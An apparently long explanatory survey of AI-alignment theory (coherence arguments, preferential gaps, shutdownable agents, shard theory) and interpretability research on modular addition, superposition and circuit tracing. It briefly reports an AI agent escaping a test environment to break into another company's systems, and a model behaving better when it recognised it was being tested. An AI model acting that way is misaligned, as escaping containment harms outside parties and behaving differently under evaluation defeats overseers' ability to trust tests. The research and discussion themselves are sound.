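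They concede that a language model may have no complete short description, since the mechanism behind a single behaviour could be spread over a thousand places in the network. They compare the problem to a burning log. Nobody may ever predict which splinter will become the first ember to drift west, but people still learned what fire is and how to control it.

The comparison works well for general questions, such as why larger networks make fewer errors. It is less reassuring about the goals of a particular model. If those goals depend on accidents of its training, they may be as hard to predict as where an ember will land, and whoever releases the model needs to know what they are. Yudkowsky and Soares would agree, and they conclude that nobody should try to turn a system like ChatGPT into a superintelligence. They hope that a mature science would let people build a different kind of AI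 that they understood from the start.

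## The dispute over whether rationality has a simple theory, from 2018

In 2018 Richard Ngo asked whether intelligence is a concept like momentum or more like evolutionary fitness. An object's momentum is its mass times its velocity, and total momentum stays the same when objects collide. For example, if a 2 kg trolley moving at 3 metres per second hits a stationary 1 kg trolley and sticks to it, the pair moves off at 2 metres per second, whatever the trolleys carry.

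Fitness is an organism's success at leaving offspring. Biology makes little sense without it, but nobody can write a short equation for the fitness of a bear. It depends on the bear's fur, teeth and liver, on the salmon in the river, and on how all of these work together. Ngo argued that a short equation is impossible because any correct one would have to describe nearly the whole animal and its surroundings.

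Realism about rationality is the view that intelligence, like momentum, can be described by a simple theory. Ngo thought several other beliefs came with it, including that there is an ideal theory of decision-making, that people's idealised values would converge much as Yudkowsky hoped, and that contradictory preferences are bad even when they do no harm. He didn't count AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, as a simple theory of intelligence, just as physics isn't a simple theory of biology even though it applies to every cell in a bear.

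Ngo doubted realism about rationality mainly because the intelligence we know about, in people, animals and neural networks, is messy. The best evidence against his view is that human minds cope with many tasks they didn't evolve for. He answered that an animal can also thrive in a new environment, as rabbits did in Australia, without there being a formula for fitness. His reply weakens the evidence for realism but isn't evidence against it, and Ngo said he was explaining his position more than justifying it.

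He also described arguing about morality with a friend, who said that accepting a contradiction among one's moral preferences was like accepting that 51 is prime. Ngo thought moral preferences were more like tastes in food. A person may want their tastes to be consistent, but may ignore that wish if the tastes are strong enough. The friend expected such contradictions to wreck the thinking of a much smarter version of Ngo. Ngo replied that a much smarter mind could still be a patchwork, and that there might be no single correct way to make him smarter. If so, there may also be no single answer to what he would want if he knew more and thought faster.

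By 2020 Ngo had reframed the disagreement. He wrote that the crux is how much we can learn from the limit of arbitrarily high intelligence about the AI systems we are worried about. Some limits are very informative. Real gases behave more like an ideal gas as they get thinner, so physicists can start with the ideal and add corrections. But real animals don't approach a perfectly fit organism, which would presumably live forever and have infinitely many children, and thinking about one would probably not have helped Darwin. Ngo suspected that perfect rationality is like perfect fitness. His version of the question is better because nobody disputes that theorems about ideal agents exist, only whether they apply to anything an engineer will build.

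### Does agent foundations need realism?

Abram Demski, one of the MIRI researchers who described the problem of embedded agency, reviewed Ngo's essay and called the view it described a straw man. He himself thought rationality was more like fitness than momentum, and his support for agent foundations didn't depend much on which it resembled. Biologists can't calculate a bear's fitness from first principles, but they have a theory of evolution, and Demski wanted an equivalent theory for rational agents.

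The Price equation, which came up in the same discussion, shows how exact a theory built on fitness can be. In its simplest form it gives the change in the average of some trait from one generation to the next:

Δz̄ = cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z is the trait, w is the number of offspring, a bar means an average, and the covariance cov(w, z) measures how much w and z vary together. Suppose half of a population of aphids are 1 mm long and have 10 offspring each, while the other half are 2 mm long and have 30 each. If offspring are exactly as long as their parents, the covariance is 5 and the average number of offspring is 20, so the average length grows by 0.25 mm, from 1.5 to 1.75. The equation doesn't explain why longer aphids have more offspring.

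Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher then at the University of California, Berkeley, doubted that a theory of this type would help engineers, who build complicated things in layers. A programmer who adds two numbers in Python doesn't have to think about the circuits that do the addition, because the result is almost always right. If a design depends on 20 layers and each is 99% reliable, all of them work 82% of the time. If each is 90% reliable, all of them work only 12% of the time. Shah thought less exact theories could support conclusions one step away, such as that overusing antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria, but not many layers of further theory. He thought someone who wants to know how an antidepressant works should study animals that have taken it, even if the general question of what makes animals fit is fascinating.

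Demski answered that biologists have built theories on the concept of fitness. Kin selection, for instance, predicts that a gene for helping a full sibling can spread if the sibling gains more than twice as many offspring as the helper loses. He also had a different model of how to become confident that a system is safe, taken from computer security. Experts there look for an argument that relies on only a few assumptions, each very likely to be true, rather than trying to predict exactly what attackers will do. Shah replied that the assumptions have to be about the system someone actually builds, and that a vague theory of rationality would make them hard even to state.

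They eventually agreed that their disagreement depended on whether a theory of rationality could be precise enough to build on. So agent foundations can be worthwhile as science without realism about rationality, but it needs something close to that realism to provide the kind of guarantee that Dalrymple and colleagues want. Demski argued for the research partly because he thought developers were so unlikely to align advanced AI without better theory that it made sense to work as though the theory would arrive in time.

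He also denied that agent foundations studies only the limit of perfect rationality, since logical induction is about reasoners with limited computing power. But he granted that researchers usually start with an unlimited ideal and then adapt it to realistic limits. Ngo didn't expect this approach to make much progress if the ideal was incoherent.

### Every behaviour maximises something

The coherence arguments seemed to make it possible to predict how advanced AI would behave without settling any of this. Yudkowsky argued that strong enough optimisation would remove any incoherence that humans could predict, because incoherence is wasteful. Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, sets out the resulting argument that we should expect very capable AI systems to behave as if maximising expected utility. Many readers went further and inferred that such systems would pursue goals relentlessly,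 gather resources and resist being switched off.

That inference doesn't follow, according to Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, a 2018 essay. Take any agent at all, and let h be everything that has happened so far and a be an action. Then define

U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would in fact do a after h, and 0 otherwise

Any agent maximises a utility function that gives it 1 at every step for doing what it actually does and less for doing anything else. A robot that lies on the floor and twitches perfectly maximises such a function, but it is no threat to anyone. So the fact that a system maximises some utility function can't by itself show that the system is dangerous.

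To make the robot's actual behaviour optimal, the function must also give no points at any step after the first departure from that behaviour. Suppose the robot's twitching carries it off a ledge at the third step and destroys it. Its total is 3. Without this rule, it could have held still once, lost one point, and gone on collecting points for years.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem still has content, because most of its axioms are about lotteries and restrict an agent whose choices between lotteries we can observe. But if we see only a single sequence of actions in a world without chance, the only restriction left is transitivity, and an agent whose history keeps growing never faces exactly the same choice twice. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly back. She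 ends up where she started with less money, but the airline hasn't exploited her, because she wanted to spend some time in Paris. The same reasoning appeared in the discussion of Allais, where a fine enough description of the outcomes made any pattern of choices consistent.

Shah didn't conclude that advanced AI would be harmless. He thought people would probably build systems that pursue goals because such systems are useful, but he saw this as a claim about people and economics that no theorem can establish. Some critics replied that the coherence argument had always been conditional: if an agent cares about outcomes, it should pursue them as an expected utility maximiser does. Shah agreed that the theorems describe how a goal-directed agent should think. The remaining dispute was over why we should expect AI systems to care about outcomes.

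### Why training might favour simple goals

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's argument as technically sound, but replies that the length of the utility function's description is what matters. If a robot picks one of ten twitches at random 1,000 times, listing what it did takes about 3,300 bits, and a utility function that rewards exactly those twitches has to contain the same list. "Win at chess", by contrast, is far shorter than a list of a good player's moves in every position. On this view, an agent is goal-directed when its goal can be described much more briefly than its behaviour. Shah had considered and rejected a similar definition, but it does identify what his constructed utility function lacks, which is a short description. The definition also bears on whether agency has a clean theory, since a goal that takes as long to describe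 as the behaviour predicts nothing new.

Wentworth and Lorell's *A simple toy coherence theorem* restricts the agent in another way. It assumes that the world is deterministic and that the agent cares only about the final state. Suppose an agent can reach either a park or a library from each of two crossroads, and it goes to the park from one and the library from the other. No ranking of final states fits both choices unless the agent values the park and the library equally. If an agent's choices contain no conflicts of this kind, some value function over final states makes all its choices optimal.

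The result matters only because different paths lead to the same place. If paths branch and never rejoin, an observer can explain any path as the best way to reach wherever it ended. Even in the real world, the laws of physics carry traces of the past into the future, so a person's refusal to ever use their little finger could count as a preference about the exact position of every particle in 2050. Saying that an agent cares about outcomes is therefore informative only if someone can describe those outcomes without mentioning every particle.

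Grace objects that Shah's argument is about what is logically possible, when we need to know what is likely, and that coherence concerns an agent's internal preferences as well as its behaviour. For example, two couples might be sitting in parked cars, one enjoying a chat and the other stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other partner wants to swim in the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the second couple has a reason to settle their disagreement and drive off.

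In another of Grace's examples, a software assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades for $2 to one with morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays $6 for something no better than the original $5 membership. We could invent a utility function that this behaviour maximises. But if the assistant prefers money to nothing, then the assistant, its maker or its user has a reason to correct the behaviour. Grace expects such corrections to make behaviour less wasteful and therefore more goal-directed. She admits that nobody knows how strong this pressure is, and notes that people still choose inconsistently in the Allais paradox.

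Ngo replied that the more serious gap was conceptual, because nobody had explained what it means for a real machine to have coherent internal preferences. Greater ability also doesn't always bring greater coherence. A student who has just read a textbook may be able to solve more problems than before, even though the new ideas don't yet fit together in the student's mind.

When the debate resumed in 2026, a defender of the coherence argument said that training should remove any tendency to go in circles. Reinforcement learning trains a system by strengthening whatever earned a reward, and the reward usually depends on later results, so a system that wastes effort going in circles will score badly. The defender's example was an OpenAI agent that escaped a test environment and broke into another company's systems while pursuing a cybersecurity benchmark, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The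 real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*.

This is a good argument, but it depends mostly on how the system is trained. According to one reply, the case first needs an argument that the system cares about outcomes, and coherence and its consequences follow from that. Developers increasingly train models on whether the final answer is right, which is a reason to think those models will care about outcomes. But this supports a forecast about systems trained that way, not a law about all intelligent agents. Shah now finds it more plausible than he once did that reinforcement learning with large networks will produce very powerful AI, and so that such AI will pursue goals.

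### An egg and a wedding album

Shah granted that powerful agents would look like expected utility maximisers. The philosopher Elliott Thornley denied even this in 2023. Writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems*, he examined the theorems that AI safety researchers had cited and found that none proved their claim that an agent must maximise expected utility or else risk choosing a strategy that is worse by its own standards.

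Bad strategies don't appear in Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for example. Dutch book arguments show that an agent with inconsistent probabilities can take bets that are certain to lose money, but they put no limits on its preferences. The complete class theorem links maximising expected utility with avoiding strategies that are never better than an alternative and sometimes worse, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson collected money pumps for each axiom in a 2022 book, but those for the three axioms other than completeness assume that preferences are complete.

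A lot depends on completeness, the axiom that an agent can compare any two options. Its defenders may say that an agent always has to choose something, and that if it has no preference it must be indifferent. Thornley answers that there are two ways to lack a preference. Someone who is indifferent between two piles of ten dollar bills will choose whichever pile gets an extra dollar. But someone who can't decide between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be undecided when the egg comes with a dollar. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and it violates completeness.

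A preferential gap seems to leave an agent open to exploitation. Let A be the egg with a dollar, A-minus the egg alone and B the album. The agent prefers A to A-minus but has no preference between B and either of them. It can take A or move on to a choice between B and A-minus. Since it doesn't prefer A to B, it may move on, and since it doesn't prefer B to A-minus, it may then take A-minus. It ends up a dollar worse off than if it had taken A, even though it knew about both choices from the beginning.

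But it doesn't have to do this. Thornley's agent follows a simple rule against choosing any option worse than one it has already turned down. Once it has turned down A, it can't take A-minus, so it takes B. It loses nothing by its own standards, because it never preferred A-minus to B.

The rule never makes such an agent act against a preference if its preferences are transitive and it can foresee its later choices. Suppose the agent has turned down x and must now choose between y and z. If y is worse than x, the rule forbids y, so the agent must choose z. That would go against its preferences only if z were worse than y. But then, by transitivity, z would also be worse than x, and an agent that looked ahead would have taken x rather than be left with two worse options.

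Critics objected to the title of *There are no coherence theorems* because Yudkowsky had used "coherence theorem" more loosely, for any result showing that agents who avoid some kind of self-defeating choice are consistent in some way. One commenter thought Thornley needed a more compelling case against completeness and against other possible Dutch book arguments. Others thought the rule looked ad hoc. It does depend on foresight. If the agent has turned down both x and an unrelated option v, and then unexpectedly has to choose between slightly worse versions of each, the rule forbids both. Thornley replies that a loss caused by not knowing what is coming needn't reveal a defect in the agent's preferences. This is a fair defence of the agent's rationality, but it is less reassuring to an engineer, whose system will face many unexpected choices.

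Still, the argument shows that a capable agent can avoid money pumps without a utility function. Under the rule, the agent's choices depend on what it has previously turned down, so an observer who sees only the current options can't fully predict what it will choose.

### Using the gap for safety

Thornley had a practical reason to care about completeness. If an AI system prefers to run for longer, it may resist being shut down, and if it prefers to stop early, it may try to get itself shut down. A system with complete preferences could avoid both preferences only by valuing short and long runs exactly equally, and any small change to the value of either would then make it prefer one. If the system instead had a preferential gap between short and long runs, a small change needn't create a preference.

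The idea also avoids some of the complexity of human values. Teaching a system never to resist shutdown requires deciding what counts as resisting. Manipulating the user into leaving it on counts, but doing such good work that the user wants to leave it on doesn't, and the difference depends on what people care about. Having no preference between runs of different lengths is a much simpler condition. A clean specification might therefore give some safety here, even though human values are messy.

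For *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2025), Thornley and colleagues trained small agents to have no preference between short and long runs. The agents collected coins in simple grid worlds, where they could press a button to delay shutdown. The reward shrank whenever an agent kept choosing the same length of run, so the best strategy was to vary the length at random and collect as many coins as possible in the time available. The agents learned this strategy. It is encouraging that ordinary training can produce such behaviour, but the most important objection concerns agents reconsidering their own preferences, which a small agent in a grid world has no opportunity to do.

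### A contract about pizza

Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that an agent with preferential gaps has a reason to get rid of them. John Wentworth had earlier defended such agents. He had concluded that a financial market can be impossible to exploit without maximising any utility function. Nate Soares persuaded him that he had overlooked contracts.

In their example, John and David share a pizza and swap it for another only if both prefer the new one. These are the utilities they assign to three of the toppings:

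| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni |
|---|---|---|---|
| David | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| John | 2 | 1 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. As a pair, they have a preferential gap between anchovy and each of the other two toppings, the same pattern as with A, A-minus and B.

Suppose that half the time they have mushroom and someone offers them anchovy, and half the time they have anchovy and someone offers them pepperoni. If they veto both swaps, David averages 2 and John 1.5. If they agree beforehand to give up both vetoes, they still have anchovy half the time, but pepperoni replaces mushroom the other half, and their averages rise to 2.5 and 2.

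If one offer comes up more often than the other, the same contract can hurt John or David. Suppose that a quarter of the time they have mushroom and are offered anchovy, and the rest of the time they have anchovy and are offered pepperoni. David would then average 2.5 with the vetoes and 2.25 without them. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising. If John always gives up his veto and David gives up his with probability one third, they still end up with anchovy 75% of the time, but the other 25% is pepperoni instead of mushroom. David now averages 2.75, and John's average rises from 1.25 to 1.5. Wentworth and Lorell argue that as long as an agent has gaps of this kind in its preferences, some such contract will improve its results, so only an agent that maximises a utility function has no reason to change.

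They present the argument as a sketch and acknowledge its problems. John and David never look ahead when trading but do look ahead when signing the contract, and they have to agree about which offers are likely. The argument also assumes that an agent with a gap in its preferences keeps what it has, as a committee does when every member holds a veto. Thornley's agent may instead take either option, and it may lack a preference for reasons unrelated to an internal committee.

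Both results can be correct. An agent with incomplete preferences can avoid a sure loss, as Thornley shows, and may still miss a gain, as Wentworth and Lorell show. Safety depends on whether a real system would notice such gains and be both able and motivated to rewrite its preferences to capture them. A system that did so might come to prefer longer runs to shorter ones, which would give it a reason to resist shutdown.

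### Shard theory

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's shard theory, published in 2022, describes an agent that is more like a committee than a single maximiser. It is mainly a theory of how people come to have values. It assumes that most of the cortex starts out roughly blank, learns to predict what it will sense, and learns from reward.

When a baby happens to get juice in its mouth, the sugar triggers an innate reward signal, which strengthens whatever thoughts and movements led to the juice. At first the baby may learn only to reach for juice right in front of it. Later it can picture juice in the next room, and the same process strengthens planning to go there. Pope and Turner call the result a shard of value, meaning a set of learned tendencies that came from similar rewards and become active in similar situations. An adult has many shards, such as those for friends, food and reputation,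 and those active at a given moment compete to influence what the person does.

Shard theory explains why values often depend on context. Many people would ruin an expensive suit to save a child drowning in front of them, but wouldn't donate the same amount to save a child far away. This would be puzzling if one utility function over outcomes governed both choices, but it is what we would expect if concern for children grew out of encounters with children who were nearby and visibly upset. The theory also implies that people don't simply want reward. Someone who has never taken heroin has no shard for it, and their existing shards, such as those for family and work, will steer them away from it. Pope and Turner hoped that AI systems trained by reward would likewise acquire many partial values instead of one goal that they pursue to extremes.

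Pope and Turner, like Sutton, combine a simple account of learning with a complicated account of what is learned, so they don't reject clean theories altogether. But unlike temporal-difference learning, their theory has no equation for how strongly a shard will form or which shard will determine a choice when shards conflict, so it can explain many choices afterwards without predicting them.

Shard theory's account of human values may also leave out too much biology. The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected in 2022 that twin studies find genetic influence on many values, including political and religious ones, which is surprising if people learn their values from experience with a few innate rewards. Genes could produce some of this influence indirectly, by making certain experiences more rewarding for some people than for others. That would be compatible with shard theory,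 but much of the explanation would then depend on the innate rewards, which the theory describes in little detail.

An objection more relevant to AI is that shards may not survive reflection. A system intelligent enough to notice that its drives undermine one another could find a bargain between them, like the one John and David made, and end up with a single utility function. A comment on *Contra strong coherence* argues that it matters which kind of agent we get, because an agent maximising one simple utility function and an agent made of "contextually activated heuristics" would behave very differently in extreme situations. But a bargain among a thousand drives would give some weight to each, so the resulting agent could be perfectly coherent and still have values that take a book to describe. Even if coherence arguments succeed, therefore, they are no evidence that an agent's goal will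 be simple.

A comment on *Is strong coherence anti natural* suggests that a system's real, fixed goal might be whatever process determines which shards form in a new context and which ones change. There is reason for caution, because natural selection determined which drives people have, yet people don't pursue reproductive success as their underlying goal, as Tooby and Cosmides pointed out. The process that edits an AI system's shards would be its goal in the worrying sense only if the system planned around that process and protected it from interference. Researchers would have to examine the system to find out whether it does.

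## What is found inside trained neural networks, 2020 to 2026

In March 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues, then at OpenAI, published an essay on how a network that classifies photographs works inside. They proposed that such networks consist of features and circuits. A feature is a pattern of activity that stands for something, and a circuit is a set of connected features that performs a computation. In one circuit, a car detector responds most strongly when window detectors are active near the top of an area and wheel detectors are active near the bottom.

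"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" (2020) conjectured that similar features and circuits recur in different networks, which it called universality. Its evidence included curve detectors in four networks with different designs. If universality holds widely, researchers can build a catalogue of circuits and reuse it across models. Otherwise, they may have to start again with every new model.

### Addition on a clock face

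The clearest success so far is a small network that does modular addition, in which the count starts again after a fixed number. On a clock it starts again after twelve, so eight o'clock plus six hours is two o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained networks to do this with 113 numbers instead of twelve, so that 100 + 50 gives 37.

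Their main network turns each number a into an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, and stores the angle's cosine and sine. The whole number k, called a frequency, sets how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 go round the circle. The network then combines the two inputs using identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

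A third identity gives each possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

The score is highest, at 1, when c is the right answer. But with k = 14, an answer off by 8 still scores 0.998. The network therefore adds the scores for five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the answer off by 8 scores only about 1.4.

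This network has more than 200,000 weights, but a formula that adds five weighted cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in its scores. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's scores with the formula's, the error on new addition problems fell by about 80%. Removing the five cosines' frequencies from the network made it no better than chance, while removing all the other frequencies slightly improved its performance.

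The explanation also cleared up a puzzle about training. The network was trained on 30% of the possible sums and soon memorised them, but it got most of the others wrong until about 10,000 passes through the data, when it suddenly got nearly all of them right, a change researchers call grokking. By tracking the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues found that the general method had been developing gradually for some time before the test results gave any sign of improvement. The sudden improvement came when training removed the memorised answers.

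### Clocks and pizzas

A small change in design seemed to produce a different method. Nanda's network could learn how much weight to give each input when combining them. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) fixed these weights to be equal, which makes it hard for the network to multiply its inputs as the trigonometric identities require. The new network averaged the two points on the circle instead.

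On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 5 lies in the direction of 3, and so does the midpoint of 2 and 4. Both pairs add up to 6. On a twelve-hour clock, 7 and 11 also add up to 6, and their midpoint is on the same line through the centre, towards 9. The network can therefore find the sum by identifying the line closest to the midpoint. Zhong and colleagues called this the pizza method, because the regions around these lines look like slices, and called Nanda's method the clock.

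The pizza method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the face. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. The network handles these cases by using several circles with different frequencies, since two numbers that are opposite on one circle usually aren't opposite on another. In a version of the task with 59 numbers, accuracy was 33% with one circle and 91% with three.

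Zhong and colleagues also found networks that ran several imperfect versions of the pizza algorithm in parallel, and some that didn't use circles. If a task this simple has so many solutions, a catalogue of the circuits in a language model could be impractically long.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, replied that clocks and pizzas are versions of a single, more abstract method. The method resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which implies that the remainders from dividing by 7 and by 13 identify any number below 91. If the remainders are 2 and 5, the number must be 44. In the networks, each neuron narrows the answer down to numbers that are close together on one of the circles, and only the right answer fits all the circles well. McCracken and colleagues calculated that the number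 of frequencies a network needs grows with the logarithm of the number of positions on the clock, so squaring the number of positions only doubles the number of frequencies. Their trained networks closely matched this prediction.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, much the same team (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) then examined two of the networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained. They analysed all the neurons with the same frequency as a group, whereas earlier researchers had often studied them one at a time. The supposed clock network contained the same flat disc of midpoints as the pizza network. The team concluded that the clock method is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

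The two networks still differ. For example, the pizza network's confidence depends much more on how far apart the two inputs are. Whether they use "the same algorithm" therefore depends on how detailed the description is. Someone compiling a catalogue of circuits can ignore such differences, but they may matter for predicting which sums a network will get wrong.

The circle is very common. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) lists seven earlier studies of modular addition that found it. The paper points out that the 113 possible answers lie on a circle in two dimensions, whereas an established theory of how networks arrange their categories predicts that they should spread out over 112. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that even an image-generating network, with pictures as inputs and outputs, learned to add using periodic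 features and trigonometric identities. This is good evidence for universality on one task, though that task has an unusually elegant solution.

### Three features in two neurons

In 2020, Olah and colleagues found that some neurons respond to several unrelated things, such as the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. One likely cause is superposition, in which features overlap so that a network can represent more of them than it has neurons.

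Suppose a network has two neurons but needs three features. It can represent each feature as a direction in a plane, with the directions 120 degrees apart:

| | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 0 | 1 |
| Feature B | 0.87 | −0.5 |
| Feature C | −0.87 | −0.5 |

The network reads a feature by measuring how far the activity extends in that feature's direction and setting negative values to zero. If only A is active, the measurements for A, B and C are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which become 1, 0 and 0, so all three readings are correct. If A and B are both active, the measurements are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the network reads A and B at half strength and C as zero.

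This interference matters little if features are rare. If each is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, then two or more are active together in only about 1% of the cases where any is active. Most of what a language model has to represent is rare. For example, few sentences mention Micronesia or sea urchins. A network with thousands of neurons can also represent far more features than it has neurons, with only slight overlap between any two features.

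The network is orderly when described in terms of the three directions, but a researcher who studied only the second neuron might conclude that it was disorganized, because that neuron goes up for A and down for both B and C. To find such directions in real models, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to reconstruct the first network's activity from a long list of features, with only a few active at a time.

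### How language models add

Language models learn arithmetic from general text, so they might not use methods as neat as those of the small networks. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied four language models on problems such as 226 − 68. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics", in which each neuron applies a simple rule, rather than a general algorithm or memorised answers. One neuron in Meta's Llama 3 raises the scores of all answers from 150 to 180 when the correct result is in that range. Other neurons respond to different patterns, such as the first number being even. No single rule determines the answer, but many of them slightly raise the score of the correct one, 158.

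About 200 neurons in each of 16 layers were enough to do the arithmetic, and Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of them to some kind of rule. Switching off all the neurons for one rule cut accuracy on the problems it applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and affected other problems less. They acknowledged that people had defined the categories of rules, which might not match how a model divides up the work.

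Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found more order in two of the same models and a newer version of Llama. All three represent a number as a point on a kind of helix, combining a straight line for the number's size with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. The circle of 10 corresponds to the last digit, and the circle of 2 to whether the number is odd or even. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that the models add by rotating these circles, much as in the clock method. The helix worked less well for some other tasks, including division and multiplying by 1.5, so it is probably only part of how the models represent numbers.

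The two accounts may partly describe the same thing. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model represents the months on a circle of twelve, so the researchers expected it to add by going round that circle. Instead, it works out 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. It uses the same neurons for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

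Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of one layer. Switching them off cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the layer's other neurons cut it only to 86%. The researchers also copied the relevant activity from a question about months into an unrelated sum. In more than 60% of cases, the model then gave the total from the months question, such as 14, or that total plus 100.

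Many of these neurons look like heuristics when examined one at a time, but as groups they are much closer to an algorithm. One neuron responds when the starting hour is a multiple of five and the number of hours to add is 1, 6, 11 and so on. The neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group's combined output points to the sum's position on a circle of that size. For 18 + 4, the groups with periods of 5 and 10 both point to 2, and the group with a period of 2 indicates that the sum is even.

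Feucht and colleagues' result doesn't refute Nikankin and colleagues, who studied four operations and many more layers. It explains only the addition step in one model and leaves open how the model turns a total of 14 into February. That later step causes many of the model's mistakes. When the model gave the wrong month for a question such as "What is twenty months after October?", copying its internal activity into an addition problem still produced the correct total (here, 30) 63% of the time.

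### Tracing circuits in Claude

Arithmetic is convenient to study because researchers know what the right method could look like. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe a more general technique developed at Anthropic. They train a replacement model that imitates parts of the original, using features that are easier to interpret than neurons. For a given prompt, they draw a graph of which features influenced which others on the way to the output. Finally, they suppress or activate some features in the original model to check that the output changes as they would expect from the graph.

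Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 30 million features. To complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated features for Texas and then features for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". When the model had to write a line rhyming with "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before it began the line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features made it write a different line ending in "habit".

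For 36 + 59, the graph has two main paths. One estimates that the sum is near 92, and the other computes its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the standard school method of carrying the 1. The feature for adding 6 and 9 is also active outside arithmetic problems. In a citation of volume 36 of a journal whose first volume appeared in 1960, it helps predict that the publication year ends in 5, because 1959 + 36 = 1995.

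Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they believe they found only a small fraction of what the model was doing. They describe "massive complexity" as their most consistent finding. Almost every prompt activated several mechanisms in parallel.

Some of that complexity may come from the method. In tests on a smaller model, the replacement predicted the same next word or word fragment as the original only half the time, although Ameisen and colleagues had left out the easiest cases. The technique also takes as given which earlier words the model draws on at each step, so it can't explain why the model uses them. And even when the researchers keep only the most influential features, a graph may still have hundreds of them and tens of thousands of connections.

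### Do different networks converge?

Universality could hold for what networks represent even if it fails for how they compute. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues at MIT proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. They gave pictures to vision models and the captions to language models, and compared which items each model treated as most similar. Better language models agreed more with the vision models. But the best match scored only about 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement, and they left open whether that counts as strong or weak.

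Later tests support a more modest version of the claim. In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues translated one model's representations of text into another's without any matching examples, which would be impossible if the two had no structure in common. But in 2026 Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić showed that larger networks can get higher similarity scores just because they are larger. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry disappeared, though the networks still placed the same items close together.

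A shared representation doesn't guarantee a shared method. Llama 3.1 represents the months as a circle, which a modular adder would need, but doesn't use the circle to add. *Artificial Unintelligence?* (2026) describes an earlier study in which the circuits for two language tasks shared 78% of one type of component, and repairing four of the shared components fixed performance on one of the tasks. The 2026 paper tests circuits with little overlap and concludes that mismatched operations limit their use of the structure they share.

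Convergence in how models represent the world would help alignment researchers apply what they learn about one model's concepts to the next. It would be weaker evidence that the models' goals also converge. There is reason to expect models that learn about the same world to represent it similarly, but models that represent it in the same way could still have different goals.

### Complete explanations or useful ones

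In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, announced that it had given up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team would instead choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, measure progress on concrete tasks and use the simplest method that worked. Nanda's earlier explanation of how a network performs modular addition had been a leading example of work toward complete reverse-engineering.

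Its main argument was that partial understanding had already been useful, while complete understanding still seemed far off. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the model's rate of misbehaviour dropped to zero, largely because the model had become better at recognising tests. Without needing to explain the whole model, Anthropic's researchers found a direction in its activity associated with recognising a test. When they subtracted that direction, the rate rose to about 8%.

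DeepMind's team had also spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. The autoencoders' reconstructions of models' activity became more accurate, but nobody knew how much accuracy was needed for them to be useful. The team had predicted that classifiers built on the autoencoders' features would work better on unfamiliar data, but mostly they didn't. The team still considers the technique good for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

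The same month, Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the goal of fully understanding neural networks in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values, which can mislead a programmer in ways a proper debugger would immediately correct. Gao also argues that someone who knows why a safety method works can better judge whether it will keep working in a very different future system.

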